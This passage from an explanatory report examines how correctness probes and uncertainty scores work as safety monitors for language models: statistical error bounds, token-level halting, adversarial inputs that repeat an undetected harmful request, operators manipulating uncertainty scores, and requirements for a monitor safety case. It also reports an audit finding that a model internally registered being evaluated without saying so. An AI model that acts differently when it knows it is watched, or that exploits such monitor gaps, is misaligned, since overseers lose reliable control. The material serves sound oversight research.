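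Phillips and colleagues therefore added a probe that predicts whether the model will answer correctly. The probe reads the model's internal state before the model writes anything, so its prediction is based on the question alone. It often assigned a higher risk to the wrong answers in the zero-entropy group. A small logistic regression combined the probe's output with the entropy.

The researchers then set target error rates from 5% to 30%. For each target, they chose the loosest threshold that met it on 150 calibration questions and measured the actual error rate on 150 test questions. With Ministral-8B on BioASQ, the entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate below 15% without rejecting nearly everything, and their actual error rates were well above the strict targets. Scores that included the probe reached lower error rates and stayed closer to the targets.

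This improvement was inconsistent. The table shows the average gap between the target and actual error rates, in percentage points, for semantic entropy alone and with the probe.

| Model | TriviaQA: entropy | With probe | BioASQ: entropy | With probe | MedicalQA: entropy | With probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.1 | 4.9 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 33.2 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.5 | 7.7 | 19.7 | 38.9 | 59.8 | 37.4 |
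| Gemma-3-4B | 21.5 | 5.7 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 51.9 | 65.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 3.6 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 19.6 | 53.2 |

Adding the probe reduced the gap in 5 of the 12 cases and increased it in 7. Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combination generally helps. Their results support this better for two other entropy-based scores that need only one pass through the model. For each of these, adding the probe reduced the gap in 8 of 12 cases.

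AUROC is not enough to judge a monitor. For Qwen3-4B on BioASQ, adding the probe raised AUROC slightly, from 0.717 to 0.722, but the gap nearly doubled. However, the largest gaps do not necessarily mean that the system released many wrong answers. When a threshold accepted no test questions, the researchers substituted the model's overall error rate, so a gap of 39 or 66 points may come mostly from a system that answers almost nothing.

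The samples are also too small to certify strict limits. If a system accepts 30 of the 150 test questions and gets them all right, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is still 9.5%.

### Evidence for very low failure rates

By the 3/n bound, an evaluator would have to label about 300,000 passed actions and find no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 100,000 passed actions is a severe error. At one minute per label, that would take 5,000 hours. The agent in the example would fail this test, because about 2 in 100,000 of its passed actions are severe errors, so a sample of 300,000 would contain about six.

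An operator can reduce the testing needed by multiplying the rate of severe errors by the fraction of those errors that the head passes. Suppose one test shows that at most 1 in 1,000 actions is a severe error, and another shows that the head passes at most 1% of severe errors. Then at most 1 in 100,000 actions is a severe error that the head passes. For 95% confidence in this combined limit, the first test needs about 3,700 random actions with no severe error, and the second needs about 370 severe errors, all of which the head must stop.

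Those 370 errors are hard to find. At 20 per million actions, the agent would need more than 18 million actions to make that many naturally, and someone would have to recognize each one. The operator could create severe errors on purpose, but the statistical guarantee would then apply to artificial errors, which may be easier to detect than the ones the agent makes in use.

Developers often test safeguards by searching for failures instead of sampling them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic tests its misuse classifiers by red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a safeguard, and by rewarding outsiders who succeed. In October 2026, it announced that it had met its goal of building an internal method at least as good at such testing as all its outside participants combined. It compared the two on its biological weapons classifiers.

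A search of this kind does not measure how often failures occur in normal use. The 3/n bound doesn't apply to a hundred failed attacks because they aren't a random sample. But against an attacker, it matters more whether someone can find a failure than how common failures are, so a monitor needs to be tested on both random cases and deliberate attacks.

### Halting partway through an answer

Most selective prediction accepts or rejects a complete answer. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also define selective generation, in which a monitor can stop a language model partway through:

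1. The model generates the next token.
2. The monitor scores the text before that token to estimate whether the token is likely to be wrong.
3. If the monitor's confidence reaches the threshold, the user receives the token and the model continues.
4. Otherwise, the system withholds the token and stops. The user keeps the text already delivered.

A system that can deliver partial answers needs two measures of coverage. Suppose a model writes two ten-token responses. The system delivers the first in full, including one wrong token, and stops the second after four correct tokens. Coverage is 50%, because one of the two responses is complete. Token coverage is the average share of each response that the user receives, which is (100% + 40%) / 2 = 70%. Selective risk is the share of the delivered text that is wrong, which is (0.1 + 0) / (1 + 0.4) = 7.1%.

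The researchers tested LEMON as a monitor on six models, each time training it on the other five, so it needed no labelled responses from the model it was monitoring. They used three tasks per model, and in 17 of the 18 combinations LEMON had lower selective risk, averaged over all levels of token coverage, than the model's own token probabilities. In one test with Llama-2-13B, LEMON cut the hallucination rate by more than 43% while users still received 90% of the text, and 73% of responses were complete. Monitoring added 6% to 8% to the time per token on the model the researchers timed.

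Stopping early has drawbacks as a safety measure. It can't take back text the user has already read or undo a command an agent has already run. A truncated answer can also be more dangerous than a complete one, for example if it gives a drug dose but stops before the warning about who shouldn't take the drug. False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks, just as false acceptances do. If each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor will cut short about 39% of correct responses that go through 500 checks.

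Averaging over tokens can also hide severe errors. One wrong digit in a 1,000-token answer raises the share of wrong tokens by only 0.1 percentage points, even if the digit is in a drug dose.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

The usual guarantees assume that test cases and future cases come from the same population, but an attacker can choose which requests to send. Suppose a monitor passes one harmful request in a million. An attacker who finds such a request can send it a thousand times, and it will pass every time if the monitor always gives it the same score. Training that rewards high scores can have a similar effect without an attacker.

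Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that a guarantee is possible even for arbitrary inputs, under certain conditions. The adversary may know everything about the trained classifier. The defence is to wait for a whole batch of inputs before deciding which to reject. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on labelled examples.
2. Collect a batch of new, unlabelled inputs.
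3. Look for another rule that agrees with the classifier on all training examples but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the batch, counting only inputs that the algorithm hasn't yet rejected.
4. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree and return to step 3. Otherwise, classify the remaining inputs.

The proof relies on the true rule and the classifier agreeing on every training example, since both label them all correctly. If the classifier's errors on inputs not yet rejected made up more than a share ε of the batch, the true rule would meet the condition in step 3, so the algorithm could not have stopped. An attacker who repeats one error therefore creates the concentrated disagreement that the algorithm searches for.

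With probability at least 1 − δ, both the share of the batch that the system classifies wrongly and the share of normal inputs that it rejects are at most

ε* = √((2d / n) × log₂(2n)) + log₂(1/δ) / n

Here n is the number of training examples and also the size of the batch. The VC dimension d measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. For a linear probe on 4,096 internal values, d is 4,097. With δ = 0.05, the limits are:

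| Training examples, and inputs in the batch | d = 10 | d = 4,097 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17% | no guarantee |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0% | 41% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.08% | 1.6% |

The drawback is that the system abstains more often. The guarantee limits rejections only among inputs that the attacker left alone. If an attacker has changed 30% of a batch and ε* is 2%, the system may reject up to 32%. If nothing in the batch resembles the training data, it may reject everything. Selective risk can also be high even when the error rate over the whole batch is low. If the system accepts 4% of the batch and half of those answers are wrong, the error rate over the whole batch is 2%, but the selective risk is 50%.

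Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some sets of rules, no algorithm can do much better than this. Keeping errors and rejections below ε can require a number of training examples and a batch size that grow in proportion to d/ε², so halving ε quadruples both.

The guarantee holds only if some rule in the set labels every case perfectly, so it doesn't apply directly to a correctness head. If the best rule is wrong with probability η, the combined rate of errors and rejections can't in general be kept below an amount proportional to √η. So when the best rule is wrong 1% of the time, errors and rejections can total on the order of 10%. The system also has to wait for the batch before answering. A chatbot that must answer immediately can't do that, but it can still review its accepted answers every night for suspicious clusters.

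The operator can also manipulate the score. Rabanser showed that someone can alter a model's uncertainty signals to hide errors or deny service while accuracy stays high. For example, a company could make its model seem unsure about one group of applicants and use that as an excuse to reject them. Rabanser's defence combines calibration audits with cryptographic proof that the company ran the calculation as stated.

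### How far Anthropic relies on internal monitors

Some newer tools extract more than a single score from a model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one module to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training, although it did not directly reward accurate explanations. When the researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model's internal state indicated that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. They checked these findings with independent methods.

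Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. The team judges that these tools can't yet serve as a primary line of defence. A correctness head is a different kind of tool and gives less information about what a model is doing, so it would need strong evidence of its own to justify more reliance.

### Dividing the work

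The theory best supports using the score where errors are fairly common, people can label them, and no single error is catastrophic, as in answering factual questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared models trained to decline questions with models that answer everything and use a separate confidence score to decide whether to withhold each answer. They set the score's threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions. Semantic entropy, the best separate score in an initial comparison, was as good as the trained model at choosing what to withhold. The original model had got about 84% to 85% of the questions that each system declined wrong.

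The researchers then trained models only to answer more accurately and fitted a new probe afterwards. Refitting was important because accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals. The error rate among answered questions was on average 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than with three methods that train a model to abstain. The operator can also change the threshold without retraining the model.

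| Use of the score | What the theory supports | Independent check needed |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding factual answers | A tested limit on the error rate, for similar questions | A regular audit of accepted answers |
| Choosing which cases people review first | A better use of limited time, if the score ranks errors well | Random review of some high-scoring cases |
| Triggering a stronger check | Lower costs than checking everything | A test of the stronger check on errors that the score passes |
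| Approving irreversible actions | No limit on severe errors without direct evidence | Permission rules or human approval, whatever the score |
| Detecting misuse or cheating | Nothing, if the labels record only correctness | A monitor trained and tested on that behaviour |
| Screening inputs from attackers | No guarantee from ordinary random tests | Adversarial testing and limits on access |

A low score can safely be used to add a check, since a false alarm mainly wastes the reviewer's time, but using a high score to skip a check that would otherwise take place is more dangerous. In the example with 20 severe errors, even a perfect reviewer who sees only the actions the head stopped can prevent just two of those errors.

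Choosing which actions to review by their possible consequences can work much better. Suppose all 20 severe errors occur among 5,000 actions that delete data or change access rights. Reviewers who checked all 5,000 would see every severe error, with less than a tenth of the reviews that the head requires. They could then use the head to look for ordinary mistakes among the remaining actions.

### What a safety case would have to show

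monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about the companies' monitors, including that they cover every internal use of a model, would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control, and can be trusted. "Coverage" here means the share of activity that a monitor sees, not the share of answers it accepts.

A company that relied on a correctness score for safety would have to show at least the following:

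- **The harm and the label.** The company defines the harm that the monitor should prevent and tests the monitor on labelled examples of it. Evidence about correctness counts only for harm that results from wrong answers.
- **No way around the monitor.** Every relevant action goes through it, and the system can still stop the action when the score arrives.
- **The pass rate for severe errors.** The company reports how many severe errors it tested, where they came from, how many passed, and the upper bound on the pass rate. An overall error rate or AUROC can't replace these numbers.
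- **Failures of the whole system.** The test covers the model, the head, any second monitor and the reviewers together. It includes the reviewers' mistakes and the number of alerts they would receive in actual use.
- **Resistance to deliberate attacks.** Testers with at least the expected attackers' skill and access try to get harmful actions past the monitor. The company also shows that it would notice repeated use of a successful attack.
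- **Limited damage when the score is wrong.** Backups, spending limits and restricted permissions keep the harm from a passed error within a stated bound, and these controls don't depend on the score.

The company also has to state which model version, settings and uses the evidence covers. If it can't show that severe failures are rare enough, the case has to rely on controls that work without the score.
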